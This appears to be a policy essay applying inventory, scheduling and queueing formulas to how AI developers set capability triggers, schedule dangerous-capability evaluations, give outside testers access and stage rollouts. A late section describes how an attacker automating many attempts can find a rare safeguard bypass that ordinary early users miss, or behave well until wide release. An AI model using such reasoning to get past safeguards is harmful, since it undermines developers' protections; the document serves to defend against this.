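| Check interval plus lead time | Trigger level if the trend is known | Trigger level if the trend is uncertain |
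|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1/2.4 of the threshold | 1/2.4 |
| 4 months | 1/4.3 | 1/4.6 |
| 8 months | 1/12 | 1/15 |
| 12 months | 1/33 | 1/46 |

Uncertainty about the trend hardly matters for a protection that takes a few months to build, but it matters a great deal for one that takes a year. A trigger is no longer useful for the year-long protection anyway, because 1/33 of a 40-hour threshold is a time horizon of about 70 minutes, which the best public models passed in 2025. A developer that still needs such a protection should start building it now, without waiting for a test result. Better still, it can do the slow parts in advance, because cutting the total time from eight months to four lets it wait until models are nearly three times as capable before it commits to the rest.

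An error of 0.3 doublings per square-root month is close to what one recent forecast implied. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of a figure between 15 and 40. That range implies an error of about 0.25. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed tasks of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, managed about twelve, a gain of 1.3 doublings where the old trend predicted 0.4.

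By November, however, Kinniment and colleagues had measured public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original guess. They used new and harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the episode shows how hard it is to tell from one surprising model whether the trend has sped up. A developer should shorten its assumed doubling time after such a surprise and be willing to lengthen it again, since starting too early usually hurts it much less than starting too late.

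The same episode shows another weakness in the formula, which assumes that ability grows smoothly, much as a shop's stock falls steadily when it sells one bag at a time. If a bakery buys 150 bags in one visit, stock can fall from safely above the reorder point to far below it. Ability also jumps when a new model arrives, and the jump between those two versions of Claude would have used up more than half of the 2.1 doublings in the worked example. Monthly checks don't help if a developer has nothing new to test for ten weeks and then has a model more than twice as capable. In that case C is the time between models, unless the developer also tests versions still in training.

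### When tests misjudge a model

So far the example has set A to zero, which assumes that the tests are right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is much more reliable than its estimate of how long they are. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty in several ways never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. But counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

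The correction for failed attempts is 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, and the systematic error is up to 1.2. If A took these values, the trigger in the worked example would move from 1/4.3 of the threshold to between 1/5.5 and 1/10. Such an error does no harm if the threshold is also a time horizon on the same tasks, because it then shifts the model's measured horizon and the threshold together. But developers usually define thresholds by what a model lets people do in the world. Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, for example, is significant help to people with a basic technical background. Software tests don't involve such people, so the error doesn't cancel out.

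An average can also hide a particular dangerous skill. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. METR reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore become reliable at a harmful task long before its time horizon reaches the length of that task.

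Outsiders may also get more out of a model than its testers did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative evaluations partly because others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Google makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does to speed up that work. It may therefore also judge its models by how much they speed up its own progress.

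Tests can also overstate capability, and by a wider margin. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a developer that relied on the benchmark would start preparing a year and a half earlier than it had to.

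Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR's own findings also suggest a gap. Models do substantially worse when people judge the whole quality of their work than when a program checks the result, and METR's human testers lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project. How much this should reassure a developer depends on the harm. Breaking into a computer system is close to a benchmark task, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked and can try again. Running a secret laboratory is much more like the messy office work in Naam's comparison. The allowance should therefore be large for cyberattacks and may be smaller for harms that need long, messy projects, though a developer would want evidence from that field before reducing it.

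Each field needs its own measurements. METR has found exponential growth in several areas outside software, but time horizons differ widely between them, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a developer sets its trigger at the bottom of a range where difficulty barely rises with task length, its models may advance several doublings in a single release. It can look for such ranges in its own tests by checking whether past models advanced along the scale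 at a steady pace.

### The numbers in developers' frameworks

Early frameworks set numerical intervals for testing. Anthropic committed to testing again whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for improvements in algorithms. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

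These figures set the time between checks, which is C in the formula. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when progress is twice as fast. A fourfold rise then takes about seven and a half months at the normal pace and under four months at the faster one. A rule based on compute therefore brings the next check forward when progress speeds up, unlike a rule based on the calendar. But a compute rule can miss improvements made after training, for instance when someone gives the model better tools, which is presumably why Google DeepMind added a limit in months.

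| Developer | Earlier rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis on releasing a significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind | Test after a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Test before the first outside release of a frontier model, with alert thresholds of no stated size |

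Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no compute multiple that triggers tests, and its remaining numbers are calendar intervals. Three to six months covered about half a doubling to one doubling on the old 7-month trend, but it covers 0.8 to 1.7 doublings at the current pace. The policy reduces this problem by requiring a separate analysis for "significantly more capable" models, although Anthropic decides which models qualify.

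In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind planned to test its strongest models "regularly" and set an alert threshold for each dangerous ability. In the April 2026 version, Google describes alert thresholds that should flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Such a threshold works like a reorder point, and Google calls the gap between it and the dangerous level a "safety buffer". Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer, but it doesn't commit to either, and it doesn't specify the buffer's size in its rules for assessing risk.

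A developer can reasonably drop a fixed number for its buffer, because four months' warning requires a larger buffer at a doubling time of 3.6 months than at 7, so a figure that was right in 2024 would be wrong now. But without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has adjusted its buffer or just let it shrink. Google may respond to an alert by raising the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sensible when the first threshold was too low, but a developer under commercial pressure would also want to raise it.

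A better rule would have developers publish the inputs they use to set a trigger, rather than the distance between the trigger and the dangerous capability. If a developer stated how often it checks capabilities, how long each protection takes to prepare, the doubling time it assumes and the degree of safety it wants, the trigger would move automatically as progress sped up, and anyone could check the arithmetic.

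A trigger also needs a planned response. Google says it may settle on specific protections only when a model reaches the dangerous level, because it can't always foresee what future models will need. If those protections take months to build, work on them would begin when they should already be finished. The response plan that follows an alert may prevent this, provided that it includes building protections as well as analysis. Anthropic commits in advance to some slow projects, including ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers, and this is the right approach for any project that takes a year.

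GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if protections were late. Anthropic has since dropped that unconditional promise, so more now depends on an early trigger.

### When a threshold can't be ruled out

Most evaluations don't clearly show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer can then wait for proof that it has, or treat the model as over the threshold until there is evidence that it isn't.

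In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Its tests hadn't established that the model could help people with basic training make biological weapons, but Anthropic couldn't rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In a small trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored 63 percent, against 25 percent for people who had only the internet. The ASL-3 protections combined classifiers for dangerous requests with stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

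The newsvendor rule gives the case for this decision. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, U the harm from leaving a dangerous model without the protections, and O the cost of protecting a harmless one. Protecting the model is worthwhile when

p × U > (1 − p) × O

which is the same as p > O / (U + O), or one minus the critical ratio. If too little protection is 19 times as costly as too much, the developer should act once the probability passes 5 percent. At 99 to 1, it should act at 1 percent. Waiting until the threshold has probably been crossed makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and for biological weapons they clearly aren't.

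The calculation also gives "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a developer without a stated probability can apply the phrase to every model or to none. Anthropic published no such figure for Opus 4, but a developer that followed its example could ask evaluators for a probability and compare it with a level set beforehand.

The rule's burden depends on which measures it triggers. For Opus 4, the protections covered a narrow range of topics and were ready at launch. Anthropic had to pay to run the classifiers, and they blocked some researchers with legitimate questions, but most users were little affected. The same approach was more disruptive for OpenAI with Astra, because it had to pause some internal work. Astra turned out to be over the threshold, so the precaution was clearly right in that case. But one case can't show how often the rule raises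 false alarms, and developers seldom learn afterwards that a protected model would have been harmless without the protections.

The rule also brings the deadline forward. A developer must have its protections in place when it can no longer rule out the danger, and with noisy tests this happens well before the model reaches the threshold. According to Cotra, METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a developer can't rule out that the model has reached a 66-hour threshold, even though the best estimate is two and a half doublings below it, or nine months at the current pace. Preparation has to begin even earlier. A developer that adopts the rule should therefore measure its distance from the point where its tests can no longer rule out the danger. It can then leave measurement error out of A to avoid counting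 it twice.

### When the tests run out

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model had completed most of METR's tasks. A test is saturated when nearly every new model passes it, and it can then show only the minimum ability a model has. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but in a February progress report METR (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

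Noisy measurement increases the safety stock in the formula. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, larger than the 0.6 from four months of forecasting. Combining the two lowers the trigger in the worked example from 1/4.3 of the threshold to about 1/7.6. As a test approaches full saturation, the interval loses its upper bound and no trigger is early enough.

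A developer that still applies the cautious rule will then treat every new model as over the threshold. This is safe for that threshold, and it may add little burden if the protections are already running. But the developer can no longer use the rule to distinguish a slightly dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. The saturated test also can't rule out that a model has crossed the next threshold, where the protections may be much more burdensome or may not exist yet. Following the rule would then mean stopping, and a developer that finds this intolerable will be tempted to abandon the rule just when the models are most capable.

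One option is to develop harder tests, which cost little by the industry's standards. Paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, or about $1 million at $300 an hour. That is a tenth of what one week's delay cost the developer in the newsvendor example. But at the current pace of progress, a test with tasks four times as long is out of date in about seven months, so developers need to order the next test before the present one fails. Each new test has its own lead time and reorder point.

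When even these tests fail, a developer can ask whether its safeguards would hold against a model that has the dangerous ability. For each threshold, Anthropic currently recommends a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become much more likely, and this argument can rest on how hard the safeguards are to get around. This is a sounder basis than a saturated test, but it requires evidence from serious attempts to break the safeguards, which a developer can't produce in the week after its tests saturate.

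Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult the remaining judgements can be. A model can meet it if AI progress runs at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. This would be more than enough to treat the threshold as met under a "cannot rule out" rule, but Anthropic's policy counts it as met if Anthropic determines that it is, so the burden is on showing that the threshold has been reached. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder precautions. An earlier trigger is most valuable for an ability that could itself shorten the doubling time, because each month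 of lead time would then cover more growth than the month before.

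## Scheduling evaluations and placing the spare time

A developer whose safeguards are ready still has to test the finished model, and tests often overrun. Most planners therefore add a few spare days to each test. The physicist and management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued in his 1997 novel *Critical Chain* that people use up spare days added to each task, and that a project needs fewer of them if it keeps them in one shared reserve.

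### How padding gets used up

Suppose a team thinks it can probably test a model's hacking ability in five days, but asks for ten to be safe. Because it has ten, it may spend the first few on more urgent work and not start serious testing until near the deadline. Goldratt called this student syndrome. If a test then breaks on day eight, the team has no spare days left and finishes late.

If the team starts promptly, the work may grow to fill the ten days, as Parkinson's law predicts. A team that finishes on day five has little reason to say so, because its manager may allow only five days next time. Even if it does, the next team may be busy until day eleven. Early finishes therefore rarely help anyone, even though late finishes delay every team that follows.

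Goldratt's method removes the padding. The planner gives each task a duration it has an even chance of meeting, and each team starts as soon as the one before it hands over. The planner then finds the critical chain, which is the longest sequence of tasks after accounting for people and equipment that several tasks need. The planner puts one shared buffer at the end of that chain and sets the date promised to customers after the buffer. Work that runs in parallel gets a smaller buffer where it joins the chain.

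### One buffer for five evaluations

Suppose a developer must run five evaluations one after another, because they share staff and computers. Half of each estimate is padding.

| Evaluation | Padded estimate | Even-chance estimate | Padding | Padding squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 days | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Cybersecurity | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Automated AI research | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
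| Attacks on the safeguards | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Checks on the final version | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 30 | 212.5 |

The padded plan takes 60 days. If the evaluations overrun independently, those that run long are partly offset by those that run short, so a shared buffer can be smaller than the five paddings combined. The buffer is the square root of the sum of the squared paddings, √212.5, or about 14.6 days. Adding it to the 30 days of unpadded work brings the whole plan to about 45 days.

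The shorter plan can also be more reliable. Suppose durations follow a bell curve, each evaluation's padding covers two standard deviations of its duration, and the shared buffer covers two standard deviations of the total. With the shared buffer, the developer misses its 45-day date about 2 percent of the time. In the padded plan, if nobody hands off an evaluation before its padded time is up, a single overrun makes the whole plan late. The chance of at least one overrun in five evaluations is about 11 percent.

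If teams always handed over their work when they finished early, the 60-day plan would almost never be late. Its 30 days of padding would cover more than four standard deviations, which makes sense only if being late is vastly worse than waiting. For most developers, the last 15 days would be wasted.

### When one cause delays every test

The saving depends on independence. If the computing cluster fails, or the developer keeps changing the model, all five evaluations slow down together and no early finish makes up for a late one. Let c be the correlation between any two overruns, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always move together. The buffer becomes

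√((1 − c) × 212.5 + c × 900)

where 900 is the square of the full 30 days of padding.

| Correlation between overruns | Shared buffer | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 days | 44.6 days |
| 0.2 | 18.7 | 48.7 |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes more than half of the saving, and a correlation of 1 removes all of it, which returns the plan to 60 days.

Outside evaluators have described one such common cause. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on its use. They quickly reach the cap, which slows every group at once. Raising the cap is a much better remedy than adding 15 days to the schedule. A developer should look for causes like this before it pools its spare time, and keep a larger buffer for any it can't remove.

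### How well the method works

Advocates say critical chain finishes projects 10 to 50 percent faster or more cheaply. Most of the evidence is success stories from companies that adopted the method, without similar projects for comparison, so some of the gain may come from managers watching projects more closely. In 2003 Tzvi Raz, Robert Barnes and Dov Dvir reviewed the method in the *Project Management Journal* and concluded that it contained valuable ideas but was not a complete way to run a project. The method also assumes that people pad their estimates. Many people are too optimistic instead, and halving their estimates makes the plan even less realistic.

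Early users of the method often set the buffer at half of the padding they had removed. In the example this gives 15 days, almost the same as the square-root rule. But for a chain of twenty ten-day tasks it gives 50 days, against 22 for the square-root rule. Researchers have studied buffer sizes more rigorously, mainly in simulations. Willy Herroelen and Roel Leus found in 2001 that the halving rule can seriously overestimate the buffer a project needs. In 2006 Oya Tukel, Walter Rom and Sandra Eksioglu tested buffers based on how heavily a project used its resources and how its tasks were connected, and found that these were smaller but still gave enough protection. Such simulations usually treat overruns as independent, so they are of little help when a common cause delays several tasks.

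Unlike most project work, safety testing has no clear end, because a team looking for ways around a safeguard can always look for longer. Work that fills the available time may therefore be useful, and a team under pressure can finish on time by searching less. Before halving any estimates, the developer should define when each evaluation is complete, for example after a set number of expert hours or attempted attacks. Otherwise it may cut testing while believing it has cut only padding.

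### Why busy evaluators cause long waits

A schedule can also slip before a test begins, because the evaluators are still working on someone else's model. If requests arrive at random and evaluations vary a lot in length, the average wait is

length of one evaluation × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of their time for which the evaluators are booked. For a team whose evaluations average ten working days, the waits are:

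| Share of time booked | Average wait before an evaluation starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 working days |
| 70% | 23 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 95% | 190 |

A fully booked team has no spare time to catch up after a long job or several requests at once, so everyone behind in the queue waits longer. If requests arrived more regularly, waits would be shorter but would still rise steeply as the team approached full booking. Two teams that share one queue also have shorter waits than two with separate queues, provided that either team can test any model. At 90 percent booked, sharing cuts the average wait from 90 days to about 43.

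Few developers would wait 90 working days for an outside test. Most would probably shorten or skip it, so an evaluator may be overloaded without having a visible queue.

Spare capacity often costs far less than the delay it prevents. Suppose a team of eight specialists is 90 percent booked. Adding a ninth lowers this to 80 percent and shortens the average evaluation to 8.9 days, so the wait falls from 90 days to about 36. At $300 an hour, the ninth specialist costs $600,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At the earlier price of $10 million per week of delay, or $2 million per working day, the hire pays off if it saves a third of a working day over the year. Even if the extra computing costs five times as much as the specialist, the break-even point is under two days.

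The specialist will sometimes have no model to test, but can use that time to build harder tests and set that work aside when a model arrives. Spare calendar time is the better choice when delay does little harm or when adding people wouldn't speed up the work, as in a trial that follows volunteers for several weeks. It may also be the only choice when the necessary specialists don't exist yet and would take a year to train.

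### How long testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models before release, based on figures that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list includes only releases for which someone published a duration, so it may not be typical of the industry.

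| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
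| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

GPT-5 had the longest window. METR received access four weeks before release, but it looked at only a few threats and did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse.

METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, so the table doesn't prove a steady decline in testing time. But by July 2026 some testers were telling Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to the arrangement being voluntary. Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access, so they can't easily demand more time.

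There are fewer figures for internal testers. The closest example in miclchen's list is the red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. More than 70 of its specialists attacked several versions of GPT-5 over several weeks, a much larger effort than any outsider in the table could make in a few days.

The clearest case of unfinished work is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given outside testers fairly short notice for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

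*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Their most likely error is then to miss a dangerous ability. A short evaluation that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than a long one that finds nothing, so a developer that has only a short evaluation should widen its safety margin elsewhere.

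Longer windows also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers must assign staff to supervise the testers, releases may be delayed, and the model can change so much in 20 working days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

The schedule should also include time for reporting. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published report. If a developer wants the public to see such findings at launch, it has to allow time for the approval as well as the tests.

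### What the rules require

Very few rules give outside testers a minimum period before a release.

| Rule | Time for outside review | Connection to releases |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Developer reports on the evaluations before release |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days of government access | Access comes before release to other partners, but is voluntary |
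| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit | None |
| White House accord | No completion date for auditors | None |
| Anthropic's policy | 30 days to comment on some risk reports | None |

The EU's code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It describes 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", which sets a strong expectation but allows exceptions. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers must submit a safety report, covering external evaluations, before they release a model.

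The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from outside evaluation. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. If evaluators are overbooked, the second exemption could let developers release models on schedule without outside evaluation, just when capable models are arriving fastest.

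In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models. The order rules out mandatory approval, and 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers only two days still complies with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The period is well placed, however, because the government gets access before other trusted partners do, so a serious finding can still stop the first stage of a rollout.

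A developer that takes part has to fit this period into its schedule. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for it. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether companies allow for it. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In November it refused to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

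Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains, but the audit covers compliance with the law and isn't tied to any particular model. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Audits like these may reveal that a developer habitually rushes its testing, but they won't delay the release of a particular model whose testing was rushed.

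Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a similar gap. It requires outside review when a risk report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The timetable doesn't require the company to wait for those comments, although it hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

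The reports also come out on a schedule that doesn't depend on when Anthropic releases models. Up to six months can pass between reports, and each describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic's separate analyses of significantly more capable models come sooner, but the policy doesn't require outside review of them.

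### When models arrive faster than tests finish

According to *Multi-Model Month*, from the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, GPT-5.5 was the third major model in its family in about eight weeks, or about one every four weeks. A team that spent 20 working days evaluating each model would be fully booked by this developer alone, and the queueing formula gives no finite wait for a fully booked team. The developer couldn't get a full evaluation of every model from that team, even if it rushed no one.

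Anthropic's releases were further apart. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 50 working days. The UK institute had three of those days for testing. The test was short because little of the interval remained once a version was ready for outsiders, not because the releases were too close together.

A developer can save full evaluations for the models that need them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists planned increases in model size and the ease of reversing a deployment among the factors that affect the timing of tests. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, so it could build on its earlier work and needed only two weeks for the evaluation. Because a series of steps that each look minor can add up to a large change, the developer should compare each model with the last one that had a full evaluation, instead of with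 its immediate predecessor.

A developer can also move some work to well before launch. Much of what testers lack time for, such as designing tests and building software to run them, doesn't require the final model. OpenAI already has outsiders review its testing methods as well as test its models, and such reviews can happen months ahead. If a test takes 15 days to design and 5 to run, testers who design it on an earlier version need only 5 days with the final model, plus a buffer.

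Developers can also prepare test materials early. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost at most $1 million, the same as half a working day of delay at the price used above. Canal would also have to bid against hostile governments, and a developer that waits until the model is finished to buy the flaws will have no time to solve that problem.

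Embedded evaluators take this furthest, because they work inside a company for months and can study training and internal use without racing towards a launch. METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which will send a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that limits on information and time still raise doubts about the strength of such evaluators' findings.

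Earlier access is also necessary because some harm occurs during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Spare time just before launch comes too late to prevent such harm, so a developer also needs spare time before employees start using the model.

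### Signs of a badly placed buffer

The most important sign is a launch date that stays fixed when earlier work runs late. Suppose the developer in the example announces a launch 45 days after it expects to finish training, and training then overruns by 10 days. If the launch date doesn't move, the testers have 35 days for work that takes 30 on average, and their chance of finishing on time falls from about 98 percent to 75 percent. If training overruns by 15 days, the chance falls to 50 percent, because the delay has used up the whole buffer before testing starts, even though the schedule still appears to include one.

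To prevent this, the developer can set the launch date by counting from the day the testers receive the final version. annawang's proposal for a minimum testing period would enforce such a rule by having the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor. The waiting period starts when the developer files the hash and restarts if the developer swaps in a new version.

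A strict restart discourages the developer from making late repairs, including those that fix problems the testers have found. In an emergency, annawang would let the auditor approve a patched model early. For ordinary repairs, a developer could agree in advance which changes need only a short retest, and keep part of the buffer for those retests.

Developers can find other signs in the records of past releases. If every evaluation ends on its last planned day, the testers are probably either stretching the work or stopping when time runs out, and the developer can tell which by asking what they left undone. If testers spend their first days waiting for accounts or a higher usage cap, the developer is using its buffer on paperwork it could have finished beforehand. If outside reviewers' comments regularly arrive after the release decision, they may improve the next model but come too late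 to make the current release safer.

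## Sizing the stages of a rollout

Tests before launch cover only the uses that testers think of. A developer can learn more from a staged rollout by watching what the first users do. OpenAI started this practice in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI feared people would use it for disinformation and spam, so it published smaller versions first and the largest 264 days after the announcement. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists four later releases of downloadable models. Three developers published their models on the day they announced them, and the fourth took eleven days.

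A stage can give the developer information about harm, and it can give defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers can use the model to break into it. These benefits call for different stages, because more early users bring information faster but also make it more likely that an attacker is among them. A developer therefore needs to know which benefit it wants from a stage.

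### What a harmless first stage proves

Suppose early users run 30,000 sessions with a new model and none causes harm. Let p be the chance that a session causes harm. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants to know how large p could be without making this result very surprising. If "very surprising" means a chance below 5 percent, the limit is where

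(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 harmless sessions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 session in 10,000 causes harm. That may still be far too many for a popular product:

| Harmless sessions so far | Highest rate of harm still plausible | Harmful sessions a day at that rate, if the public runs 10 million |
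|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The rule also helps the developer size the next stage. After n harmless sessions, a stage of m sessions should produce at most about 3m/n harmful ones on average. A developer that could remedy 30 harmful sessions can therefore make the next stage ten times as large as the last, while one that could accept only three should make it no larger. Four tenfold increases take the rollout from 30,000 sessions to 300 million, which is a month of public use in this example.

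This method fails for the worst harms. To show that fewer than one session in a billion helps someone make a pathogen, the developer would need three billion harmless sessions, and it can't accept even one failure. The developer has to rely on safeguards and expert testing for such harms, however slowly it widens access.

The rule holds only if the developer notices every harmful session. If it notices only one in five, the limit is five times higher, or 1 in 2,000 after 30,000 sessions. Some harm also takes time to appear, as when a company discovers months later that someone broke into its network. The developer should count only sessions old enough for such harm to have been discovered.

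### Why early users are a poor guide to attackers

Thirty thousand sessions may come from only 300 people. If harm depends mainly on who is using the model, the developer has 300 independent observations, which show only that fewer than 1 percent of such users cause harm.

Early users also differ from the public. A developer usually picks people it trusts, and they know it can identify them. If one member of the public in 1,000 would misuse the model and none of the chosen users would, the developer would learn nothing about that misuse from a million harmless sessions in the first stage. It can reduce this problem by choosing users for a later stage at random from everyone who wants access.

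Random selection doesn't solve the problem of deliberate attackers, because attacks don't occur at a steady rate as accidents do. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past the model's safeguards. Then 30,000 ordinary sessions have a 74 percent chance of missing the weakness, while an attacker who automates 300,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding it. The attacker can then use it repeatedly or publish it for others. A patient attacker may also behave well throughout the early stages and wait for the wide release.

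An early stage is good for finding common faults, such as a model that deletes files by mistake or a safeguard that interrupts ordinary work. A fault that affects one session in 100 will almost certainly appear within 300 to 500 sessions, so the stage can be short. A few weeks of attacks by paid specialists provide better evidence about deliberate misuse than a much longer period of use without attacks.

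### Whom a restriction delays

A developer may also hold back an AI system to give defenders a head start. Commey's model shows when this works. In it, a laboratory has finished a system that is useful for both attack and defence, and three groups want it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the system, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign rival's system. Opportunistic attackers lack those means and act mainly when a system is easy to get. The defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

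The laboratory has four options:

- keep the model on servers it controls;
- give it to selected defenders first, then publish its weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy;
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove;
- publish them at once with almost no safeguards.

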